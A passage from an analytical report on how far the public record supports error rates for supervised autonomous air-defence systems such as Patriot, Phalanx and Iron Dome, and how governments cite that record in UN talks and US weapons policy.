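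A supervisor with doubts may still reasonably let the weapon continue. Bertuccelli pointed out that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths should hold fire only when it is at least 99 per cent sure that the track is not a missile. This may explain why crews kept using automatic mode despite known problems with false tracks. Not all such decisions should be called automation bias. But the calculation also depends on how common real missiles are. In 2003 there were thousands of coalition flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot had to stop, so a crew had good reason to initially assume that an ambiguous track was friendly.

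The reply is strongest when many friendly aircraft are in the air and the shots are well spaced. For example, a veto after the first missile could have protected the other jets returning to *Harry S. Truman*. The reply is weakest when one target carries hundreds of people, because a veto would not have saved anyone aboard an airliner that the first missile had already hit.

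## What error rates can be calculated from the record

Patriot's 2003 record is the best case for calculating an error rate, because official sources give the numbers of false engagements, total engagements and friendly flights. The rate ranges from about one in five to about one in a million, depending on the denominator. For most other systems, nobody has published a denominator.

### Two errors, several denominators

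Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion of Iraq, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly jets. Friendly jets therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements, a rate that the general in charge of Army air defence training considered unacceptable and that led to Hawley's study. The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) at 41,000, which gives a rate of about one engagement of a friendly jet per 20,000 sorties.

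Both figures are correct. The first is the estimated probability that a target Patriot fired at was friendly, which matters to a battery commander deciding how far to trust the system. The second is the estimated probability that Patriot would attack an aircraft on a friendly sortie, which matters to pilots. A pilot who flew 40 sorties at that rate would have faced a risk of about 1 in 500 over the war.

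Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only two events. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 in 11 runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Two or more errors in 11 engagements would be unlikely if the true rate were 2 per cent, as would two or fewer if it were 52 per cent. The same method gives a rate per sortie between 1 in 169,000 and 1 in 5,700.

| Denominator | Number | Rate for two errors |
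|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 |
| Sorties up to 2 April, if spread evenly over 30 days | About 19,000 | About 1 in 9,600 |
| All sorties in 30 days | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Sorties multiplied by 60 fire units | 2.46 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The second row adjusts for the order, issued after the F/A-18 loss on 2 April, that barred Patriot units from firing without the Air Force's permission. Later flights were much safer from Patriot regardless of how its software performed, so including them makes the system look better. Stopping the count on the day of the second error makes it look worse. Including flights that never came within a battery's range also lowers the calculated error rate. If only a quarter of the 41,000 flights came within range, the risk to those flights was about 1 in 5,000.

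The last row is based on the Defense Science Board's remark that the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units were "in the millions". It counts one observation of each flight by each of about 60 fire units. Few flights can have passed every battery, but one battery may have evaluated the same aircraft many times, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Even the figure of 11 may depend on how one counts. The board's list of briefings includes one on Patriot "Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 firings. Patriot units may have fired several volleys at one target, so this doesn't contradict Hawley.

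None of these is an error rate for automatic mode. The numerator is probably one or two, since there is good evidence of an automatic launch only for the F/A-18, but the number of missiles that Patriot correctly engaged in that mode is unknown.

### Why rare threats make errors look common

The 18 per cent figure depends heavily on how many real missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had made the same two errors while engaging 900 missiles instead of nine, its share of false engagements would have been 2 in 902, or 0.2 per cent, even though the software would have been no better and the danger to pilots would have been the same.

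The general relation is

share of engagements that are correct = *M* × *d* / (*M* × *d* + *F* × *q*)

In 2003, the system engaged all 9 real missiles, and there were 41,000 friendly sorties. For 99 per cent of engagements to be correct, the expected number of false ones would have to be 9/0.99 − 9, or about 0.09. Dividing by 41,000 gives a chance of false engagement of about 2 in a million per friendly sortie.

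| Share of engagements that are correct | Expected false engagements | False engagements per million sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 82% (the actual result) | 2 | 49 |
| 90% | 1 | 24 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.22 |

In 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile. Under those conditions, a system that was wrong about one friendly flight in 20,000 would have needed an error rate about 22 times lower before a crew could be 99 per cent sure that a target was really a missile. This arithmetic underlies the board's complaint about Patriot's largely automatic protocol.

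Treating a sortie as a single trial is a simplification. If batteries judged each flight 60 times, and each judgement were an independent chance of error, the permitted rate would fall to about 1 in 27 million per judgement. But the judgements are not independent, because an aircraft with a dead transponder will not answer any battery that interrogates it during the flight. Some false tracks also don't correspond to any aircraft. If interference between radars created the missile track that led to the F/A-18's loss, as Hawley's account implies, such errors depend more on how many radars are running, how close together and for how long, than on the number of sorties.

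### What a clean record proves

Most operators can point to years without a known false engagement. A statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three gives the most that such a record can establish. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives, for large *n*,

95 per cent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

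After 300 trials without an error, one can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no errors, about 47,000 with one error, or about 63,000 with two.

Showing that a system meets the far stricter target of 2.2 false engagements per million sorties would take about 1.35 million sorties without an error, or 33 wars with as many coalition flights as the 2003 invasion. No armed force will record that many sorties in combat, so anyone who claims such a rate must be relying on simulation, engineering analysis or peacetime tracking.

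Small samples put only a loose upper limit on the error rate. USS *Missouri*'s four Phalanx guns were in automatic mode during the missile attack of 1991, when decoys were in the air, and did not fire. If the guns are counted as four independent trials, the rate of false engagement in such conditions was below 53 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few trials.) But the guns ran similar software and were exposed to the same decoys from almost the same place, so they were closer to one trial than four.

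Dependence between trials is a problem for large samples too. Suppose a battery tracks 300 friendly aircraft 100 times each, making 30,000 observations without an error. If errors depend on whether an aircraft's transponder works or whether its usual approach path resembles a missile's, the battery has tested only about 300 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

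The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. According to GAO, the Army changed Patriot's software twice in 1991 after the system began firing at Scuds, partly to reduce false targets. Engagements before those changes are weak evidence about how the software performed after them. An update can also add a fault, as the incomplete correction to Patriot's clock did before the attack on Dhahran.

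Suppose a gun has 60,000 error-free trials over three versions of its software, but only 3,000 with the newest. Pooling all the trials gives an upper bound of 1 in 20,000 on the error rate, while counting only those with the newest version gives 1 in 1,000. The right answer lies somewhere between and depends on whether the engineers changed the parts of the software that form and classify tracks, which outsiders rarely know.

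A new environment weakens the case for pooling records even when the code is unchanged, since years of tracking manned aircraft don't test how a system classifies small drones. Changes in procedure weaken it too. Brookings notes that Patriot crews are now allowed to engage aircraft only in manual mode, so a clean record since that change would reflect both the procedure and the software. It could not show how safely automatic mode would handle a track that Patriot had correctly classified as an aircraft.

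### What interception rates measure

Governments and manufacturers publish interception rates more often than any other figure. At most, these rates show how often a system missed a threat. A battery that fired at every object in the sky might still have an excellent interception rate, because the rate doesn't count firings at objects that were not threats.

Iron Dome's interception rate depends heavily on which rockets are counted. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* gives figures for the August 2022 fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza. About 17 per cent of the group's rockets misfired or stayed in Gaza, about 40 per cent of those that reached Israel threatened populated areas, and Israel claimed to have intercepted 97 per cent of the threatening ones. By these figures, for every 100 rockets launched, about 83 reached Israel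 and 33 threatened populated areas, of which Iron Dome intercepted 32 and missed one. That is 97 per cent of the threatening rockets, 39 per cent of those that reached Israel and 32 per cent of all those launched.

Israel's use of threatening or engaged rockets as the denominator is reasonable because the system is designed to ignore rockets that will land in fields. The rate's accuracy still depends on correctly predicting where each rocket will land. If the software wrongly dismissed a rocket that then hit a house, a rate based on engagements would exclude it.

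The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor* reports Israeli claims for 2012 and 2014. Janes (2019) reports one for two days in May 2019. The most recent is in Scheer (2026), *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*.

| Period | Claimed rate | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 85% of rockets engaged (421 interceptions) | Israel |
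| Summer 2014 | 92% of those engaged (735 interceptions) | Israel |
| 4–5 May 2019 | 86% | Israel Defense Forces |
| August 2022 | 97% of threatening rockets | Israel |
| October 2023 to May 2026 | "around 98%, even 99%" | Chairman of Rafael, the manufacturer |

Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, said that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired some 40,000 rockets in the last of these periods and that Iron Dome had intercepted most of them. He did not say how many it had tried to intercept. If 40 per cent were threatening, as in 2022, and Iron Dome tried to intercept only those, a 98 to 99 per cent success rate would mean that 160 to 320 got through. If it tried to intercept nearly all the rockets, the number would be 400 to 800. Rafael sells the system, and no independent count is available to check its figures.

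Critics have estimated a much lower rate. Shapir (2013), in *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?*, describes a study by the Israeli researcher Mordechai Shefer, an unnamed engineer and Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who also disputed the account of the Tornado's loss. They estimated that Iron Dome stopped only 5 per cent of rockets in 2012, when Israel claimed 87 per cent. Other estimates reached 30 to 40 per cent.

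The disagreement is partly about what counts as an interception. An interceptor can explode beside a rocket and damage its body but leave the warhead intact, and according to The Conversation, the videos are not detailed enough to confirm what happened to the warhead. Armstrong (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, instead looked at the harm the rockets did. His results suggest that the claims for 2012 may have been too high. But they also imply that without all its countermeasures, which include more than interceptors, Israel could have suffered over fifty times as many rocket casualties in 2014. This makes it hard to argue that the defences as a whole achieved little, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to Iron Dome.

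### The dispute over 1991

The argument over Patriot in the Gulf War is better documented. A panel convened by the American Physical Society reviewed it in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). About 80 Scuds flew well enough to land in or near Israel or Saudi Arabia. Patriot "engaged" about 44 of them, which in Pentagon usage means only that a battery launched at least one missile at each.

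President George H. W. Bush said Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. The Army's official success rate for Patriot then fell from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

The last two figures can be reconstructed from the number of engagements. Patriot made about 28 of its engagements over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Success rates of 80 per cent and 50 per cent would give about 30 successes out of 44, or 69 per cent. When the Army lowered the two rates to 70 and 40 per cent, the total fell to 26, or 59 per cent. Rescoring four or five engagements therefore lowered the overall success rate by ten points.

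The Army's project manager counted a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled a warhead, or diverted it out of the protected area. Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. A 40 per cent success rate in sixteen engagements would mean about six successes.

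According to GAO, the two documents behind the project manager's claim of 70 per cent did not support it. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, and in several cases operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The other was a draft study that covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on one engineer, who reached the impact sites days or weeks later, often after someone had filled in the crater. In the draft, a warhead counted as destroyed by Patriot if nobody reported damage, although some units had not looked for any. There was also no good comparison group. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with dud warheads, like those the Army scored as kills.

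In its final report on the subject, GAO found strong evidence of a kill, such as a Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of engagements. A summary of that report describes the denominator both as all 44 engagements, which would mean four Scuds, and as the 26 or so that the Army scored as kills, which would mean two. Either way, the figure counts only kills with strong evidence, so it does not show that Patriot missed the other Scuds.

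Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis used television footage instead and found almost no successes. GAO (1992) concluded that the videos could not establish how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. Sullivan and his co-authors found most of the technical objections to the video analysis weak and thought the Army should have used the footage. These positions are compatible, because the videos can be good evidence against a 59 per cent success rate even if they are too incomplete to establish the true rate.

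The most important omission for the safety record is the number of Patriots launched at false targets. GAO reported that batteries had made such launches, but that the project manager's assessment did not include how many. The detailed analysis accounted for only about 86 per cent of the 159 missiles launched, which leaves about 22. Crews typically fired two missiles at a target, so if all 22 had been fired in pairs at false targets, there would have been 11 false engagements and 44 real ones, a false engagement rate of 20 per cent. The testimony contains no evidence that this happened, but the published data can't rule it out.

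### "Perfect" in 2003

The Army also claimed a perfect record for Patriot in 2003. According to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003), this at first meant that Patriot had launched at nine Iraqi missiles and none had caused damage. Senior officers warned that confirming interceptions would take longer. The Defense Science Board's later review largely supported the claim, but even nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate as low as 66 per cent.

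The nine were also only some of the missiles Iraq launched. The Army's own report listed 23 launches, as Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, points out in a quote in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Most of the others need not count as failures, since Patriot was assigned only to certain areas. But the Arms Control Association notes that Iraqi cruise missiles penetrated friendly airspace and reached their targets. Those count as misses for the coalition's air defences as a whole, though they don't appear in Patriot's score.

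### Iran's missiles and the Red Sea

After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, an Israeli military spokesman claimed that the defenders had intercepted 99 per cent of the drones and missiles. In *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, Fetter and Wright (2025) estimated the rate from press reports, because neither government had released detailed data. Iran tried to fire 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, and about half failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, nine or ten hit the ground, which gives an interception rate of 80 to 87 per cent if the defenders engaged them all. Including the failed missiles and about 220 drones raises the figure to 97 per cent.

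Their estimate for the attack of October 2024 was similar, at no more than 80 to 86 per cent around Tel Aviv. They left out the Nevatim air base, where at least 32 missiles landed, because the defenders may have chosen to save interceptors for populated areas, and outside observers cannot tell whether a battery ignored a missile or missed it. The defenders mainly used Arrow interceptors, with help from American ships. Reports often credit Iron Dome with stopping ballistic missiles, which it cannot do.

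The United Arab Emirates published unusually detailed figures in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. The National (2026) reported that the country had detected 205 ballistic missiles in a week and destroyed 190, while 13 fell in the sea and two on land. The defenders therefore destroyed 93 per cent of the missiles detected, or 99 per cent if they deliberately let the 13 go and those are excluded. By 10 March the number detected had reached 262, with 19 falling in the sea and two on land. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, inferred a rate of 95 per cent from these figures, but the same two calculations give 92 and 99 per cent.

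The ministry then stopped publishing the breakdown. Binnie noticed that its announcements began to use "engaged" instead of "detected". By 29 March it had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026), but an interception rate can't be calculated from that wording.

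CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only interceptions, and that it was unclear whether any of the Gulf states' totals included American interceptions. Helicopters and fighters shot down many of the drones, so the totals also combine interceptions by pilots with those by supervised autonomous defensive systems. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait, but those losses would not lower any of these rates, no matter who fired.

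The word "engagement" has no fixed meaning in reports on the Red Sea. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea* reported in January 2025 that the US Navy's ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles since October 2023. But Fabey's *US Central Command reports drop in ballistic missile launches and drone attacks* noted that a single carrier group had counted 770 engagements by July 2024, including "non-kinetic" ones such as jamming. The White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) counted 174 attacks on US warships, and one attack can involve many weapons.

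USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets in this period. Given 400 engagements of real threats, the false share is about 0.5 per cent, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.8 per cent. Patriot's share in 2003 was 36 times as high, but this doesn't show that Aegis was safer. There were far more real targets in the Red Sea, aircraft carried out many of the 400 engagements, and the Navy has not published its count of friendly flights near its ships. A person also appears to have ordered the shots at the jets, so even a reliable rate would be weak evidence about automatic mode.

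Error rates cannot be calculated from ammunition counts, which do not show what each interceptor was fired at. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reported that the Gulf's defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors by the end of March, against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones. That is roughly two interceptors per ballistic missile, which would be normal practice, but the total could include dozens fired at debris or false tracks.

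### What is missing

The largest gap in the record is the number of hours spent in automatic mode. Officials have confirmed one false engagement by a Phalanx in that mode, when USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff in 1991. If navies have kept an average of 500 mounts in service for 40 years, and each spent 10 hours a year in automatic mode, the confirmed rate would be one error in 200,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a year, it would be one in 20 million. No public information makes either assumption more plausible than the other, and the error count is probably too low.

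A count of near misses would be almost as useful. In 2003 a friendly F/A-18 was classified as a ballistic missile, but Alpha Battery held its fire, and *Gettysburg* targeted a third jet without firing. Such cases involve much the same failure as a shootdown but are probably more common, so they allow a better estimate. If events are independent, the relative uncertainty of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, which is about 70 per cent for two events and about 16 per cent for 40. The public learned of the known near misses from a journalist and from an inquiry into a different shot, which suggests that there are others.

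Some of the evidence is classified, including the full Army and Defense Science Board reports on Patriot in 2003. The Army's scores for individual Scuds in 1991 were also classified as of 1999. Even with access to classified material, the board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

Many of the 89 or more countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences publish nothing about errors. Counting their operations as error-free would make any calculated error rate meaninglessly low.

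### Data that would allow a real rate

A usable record would begin with every occasion on which the system could have made an error, whether or not it fired.

| Data | What they would allow |
|---|---|
| Hours in each mode, by software version and location | A measure of exposure that does not mix unlike trials |
| Every friendly or civilian aircraft within range, and each change in its track classification | A rate of false engagements per aircraft, and a count of near misses |
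| Every real threat to the defended area, including those not engaged | A rate of missed threats |
| Every recommendation to fire, and what the operator did | Separate rates for the software and the crew |
| Every launch, with independent evidence of what the target was | A count that includes shots at debris, decoys and false tracks |
| Faults in IFF, radar and communications | A way to group errors that share a cause |

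Two rates would then describe automatic mode:

false engagement rate = friendly aircraft engaged in automatic mode / friendly aircraft tracked in automatic mode

missed-threat rate = real threats not engaged in automatic mode / real threats to the defended area in automatic mode

False tracks with no aircraft behind them need a separate rate, per hour of radar operation.

At least one operator could collect this data. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then head of the US Navy's surface forces, said at a conference covered by TWZ that ships send terabytes of data from each Red Sea engagement for analysis, and that specialists process it within 48 hours. Data from the first engagement took about 40 days to process. Recording would also have to continue between engagements, since nothing fires during most of the hours counted in the denominator.

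Enough cases would accumulate sooner if the count were of aircraft tracked instead of shots fired. Sixty batteries that each tracked 100 friendly aircraft a day would record 30,000 cases in five days, although many would be repeat flights by the same aircraft and so not independent. Engineers could also replay the recordings through new software, with no launcher connected, and count how often it would have fired at friendly aircraft. This would partly avoid the need to start again after every update. However, a replay can't reproduce how a tired crew reacts, or include a kind of drone or interference that no radar has recorded.

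Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep some of this data secret, because a table of missed threats would show an enemy which weapons get through. The number of friendly aircraft tracked and the number wrongly engaged would reveal much less, and a force could publish both without disclosing the criteria its software uses.

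## How governments and critics use the record as a precedent

Governments and campaigners draw lessons from supervised autonomous defensive systems, although nobody has published the data needed to calculate an error rate. Both often treat three separate claims as one: that these systems are lawful because states have long used them, that they have proved safe, and that their safety carries over to other autonomous weapons. Each claim needs different evidence, since a weapon could be lawful without having a known error rate.

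### The argument from long use

Diplomats argue about legality mainly in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, including the major military powers, and deals with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. American delegates have long argued in these talks that autonomy in weapons is nothing new and that armed forces have lawfully used systems such as Phalanx and Patriot for decades. China made a related argument on 31 August 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate wanted the talks to exclude technologies that have long existed and conventional weapons that international law already regulates.

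The long use of automatic ship guns supports a limited legal conclusion, that there is no sign of a customary ban on them. States may generally use a weapon unless a treaty or a customary rule forbids it, and a customary rule forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. (Turkey's delegate cited both parts of this test at the same meeting, to resist reading new duties into the UN text.) Dozens of countries own these guns, and other governments rarely object. Norway's statement is especially good evidence because Norway wants broad rules on autonomous weapons, yet its delegate said that close-in weapon systems raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control.

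However, there is less evidence of this practice than the number of owners suggests, because many countries may use only semi-automatic modes and most owners don't disclose which mode they use. If other governments don't know that a navy leaves its guns in automatic mode, their silence is weak evidence that they accept it.

A lawful weapon can also be used unlawfully. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in every attack. A gun that a crew may lawfully leave in automatic mode during a missile attack on the open sea could be unlawful in the same mode beside a busy air route. Older weapons are not exempt. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN group of experts, applies humanitarian law to past, present and future weapons.

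Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. Reuters' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia think it is and therefore oppose new binding rules. The United Kingdom told the August meeting that a person, and never the system, exercises judgement and is accountable under the law. In its view, states meet their duties through the controls they put in place. This position is compatible with an automatic mode, provided that the people who switch it on have judged the situation and can limit what the system does.

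Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest. In August 2026 it renewed a joint appeal with the UN that, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), stops short of a blanket ban. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, asked governments to start negotiating a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its delegate told the August meeting that the draft would be a bare minimum even if states made it binding, because it did not deal with weapons that target people. Neither organisation needs to show that Phalanx is unlawful, because both could accept its long use as a precedent for guns that fire at missiles and still reject it as a precedent for other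 weapons or targets.

### Existing systems in the UN talks of 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said in a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that whether to include "existing (defensive) systems" was controversial. The group's December 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

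The version that delegates discussed in August 2026 was narrower. It still covered a weapon if people had only defined a set of possible targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen the specific target or group of targets. Norway's delegate understood that some governments did not want to cover uncontroversial weapons, such as close-in weapon systems and certain fire-and-forget munitions, which home in on a target without further guidance. Norway saw no harm in covering them but accepted the narrower wording as a compromise. Italy preferred to leave any exclusion of specific weapons to later negotiations.

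That wording probably does not exclude Phalanx. On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch gave an interpretation that is recorded in another United Nations transcript. He said that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose, and that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if people specify only a class of targets and it picks objects within that class. In automatic mode, a Phalanx crew sets speed limits and the software picks any object that passes its tests, so Phalanx would count on this interpretation. Patriot would too, even if its crew always used semi-automatic mode, because it could still fire automatically.

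This conclusion depends on the chair's interpretation of wording that may have changed before adoption. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that the agreed text was not yet public. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced many last-minute changes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A weapon that fits the description would not be illegal for that reason alone because, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out in August, the description only sets the scope of the work.

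The CCW's review conference in November did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states told the expert group to work out an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

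Governments that want to protect existing defences will therefore have two more years to seek an exclusion, and its wording will matter. An exclusion for "defensive systems" could cover a machine-gun turret in a town or an armed drone that guards other drones. One limited to supervised weapons that fire at incoming munitions from a crewed ship or base would stay much closer to the weapons states have used for decades.

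### The American exemption

United States policy already contains an exclusion of this kind. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban any weapon. The 2012 text exempted from this review human-supervised weapons that do not select people as targets, if forces use them for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defenders can deal with one by one. The exemption covered static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms, such as ships and vehicles.

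The exemption makes sense because it covers attacks that leave little time to respond, when waiting for approval could get people killed. The crew are also in danger if the weapon fails to fire. The exemption also fits weapons that American forces had owned for years. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the directive's general requirements for testing and training.

The conditions for the Pentagon's exemption do not include a safety record. A Patriot battery defending itself or its base would probably have qualified in 2012, even though Patriot units had shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The exemption is therefore evidence that the Pentagon considered such weapons familiar and necessary, but not that anyone had measured their error rate and found it acceptable.

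Exempt weapons also cannot be compared with reviewed ones. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

That month, the Pentagon replaced the directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the basic exemption but extends it in two ways, as the table shows.

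| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | People may not be selected as targets | Only "materiel targets", meaning equipment |
| Bases | Static defence of manned installations | Defence of installations and their personnel |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
| Drones and robotic vehicles | Not covered | Covered when deployed on operations |

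Networked defence lets a weapon on one ship respond to a target that another ship's sensors are tracking. It can give crews a better picture of the airspace, which might have helped the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It can also introduce new faults, such as the unmatched IFF replies aboard USS *Gettysburg*.

The extension to drones is a larger change because it drops the requirement that the weapon protect people. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the new wording made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot, provided it fired at equipment in self-defence. Under the new wording, "defence" can also include a drone protecting itself in enemy territory, far from its operator, whereas a ship's gun defends the area around its crew. The drone exemption, as listed by DefenseScoop, does not mention time-critical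 or saturation attacks.

Some of the leading experts on these weapons helped write the policy. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper that counted 30 countries, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). His co-author, Michael Horowitz, explained the revision to Breaking Defense (2023) as a Pentagon official and called the directive's fundamental approach sound. Both know the subject unusually well, but they are not outside judges of whether the exemption is wise.

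### The revision that President Trump ordered

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the directive again, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

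Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) also listed the question of how the directive would prevent friendly fire. That question should be asked of the existing exemption too, because the best-documented errors have mostly hit friendly aircraft.

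The Pentagon is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star command for drones and robots, due to reach initial capability by October 2027. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance Hegseth issued in November to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Faster purchasing does not by itself mean more automatic fire, but Tan points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. The Pentagon could therefore give these weapons a wider role by changing a rule, without new engineering that might prompt new tests.

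Autonomous weapons also came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth had ordered a new policy in January on what uses vendors must accept. It is unclear whether either side cited Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot as a precedent. These systems would have been poor precedents for a general-purpose AI model, because a gun that applies three fixed tests to a radar track provides almost no evidence about how such a model would choose targets.

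### Safe, or just uncontroversial

The claim that these weapons have proved safe often rests on how little controversy they have caused. Norway's remark that close-in weapon systems have largely been uncontroversial fairly describes the diplomacy, but it is weak evidence of how often the guns fire at the wrong object. Governments have little reason to complain about another navy's near miss with its own aircraft, even if they learn of it.

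At most, the public record shows that ship guns have spent decades at sea with very few known false engagements. Patriot's record is worse, and its two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 rule out any general claim that supervised autonomous defensive systems have proved safe.

Critics also misuse the record when they cite Lohatla and Iran Air 655 as evidence against automatic mode, which is as misleading as counting a system's years in service as years of safe automatic fire.

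### Narrow use, or a lower standard of control

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) give the best reason to accept supervised autonomous defensive systems without accepting autonomous weapons in general. They argue that armed forces have used supervised autonomy narrowly. The systems target objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, defend places and vehicles with people in them, and have operators close by.

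Each restriction reduces a different risk. An incoming missile is easier to recognise from its speed and path than a soldier is from his appearance. Defending an occupied ship gives a strong reason to fire quickly, since delay could kill the crew. On-site operators know something about their surroundings and can cut the power if the software stops responding to their commands.

Critics' strongest argument is that limiting these systems to attacking objects and keeping operators nearby protects people less than it seems to. Aircraft are objects, but they usually carry people, and nearby operators did not save the three airmen whom Patriot units killed in 2003. Governments can also drop the restrictions one at a time, as the Pentagon did in 2023 when it exempted weapons that defend drones.

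This reply weakens the claim that existing weapons are safe more than it weakens Scharre and Horowitz's distinction between narrow and wide use. Their account is a reason not to extend the record to other weapons. If ship guns are acceptable because they fire at missiles from an occupied ship, the guns' record offers little support for a weapon that neither fires at missiles nor operates from an occupied ship.

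In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already lowered the standard of human control over force. Each generation of equipment took over another part of the work, such as forming tracks, classifying them or ranking threats. Operators formally kept the final decision but lost much of the time, information and understanding they needed to make it well. Because armed forces made these changes gradually and with little public debate, a person who can barely question the machine's output came to count as adequate control. Diplomats may then accept the same minimal role for people in newer weapons.

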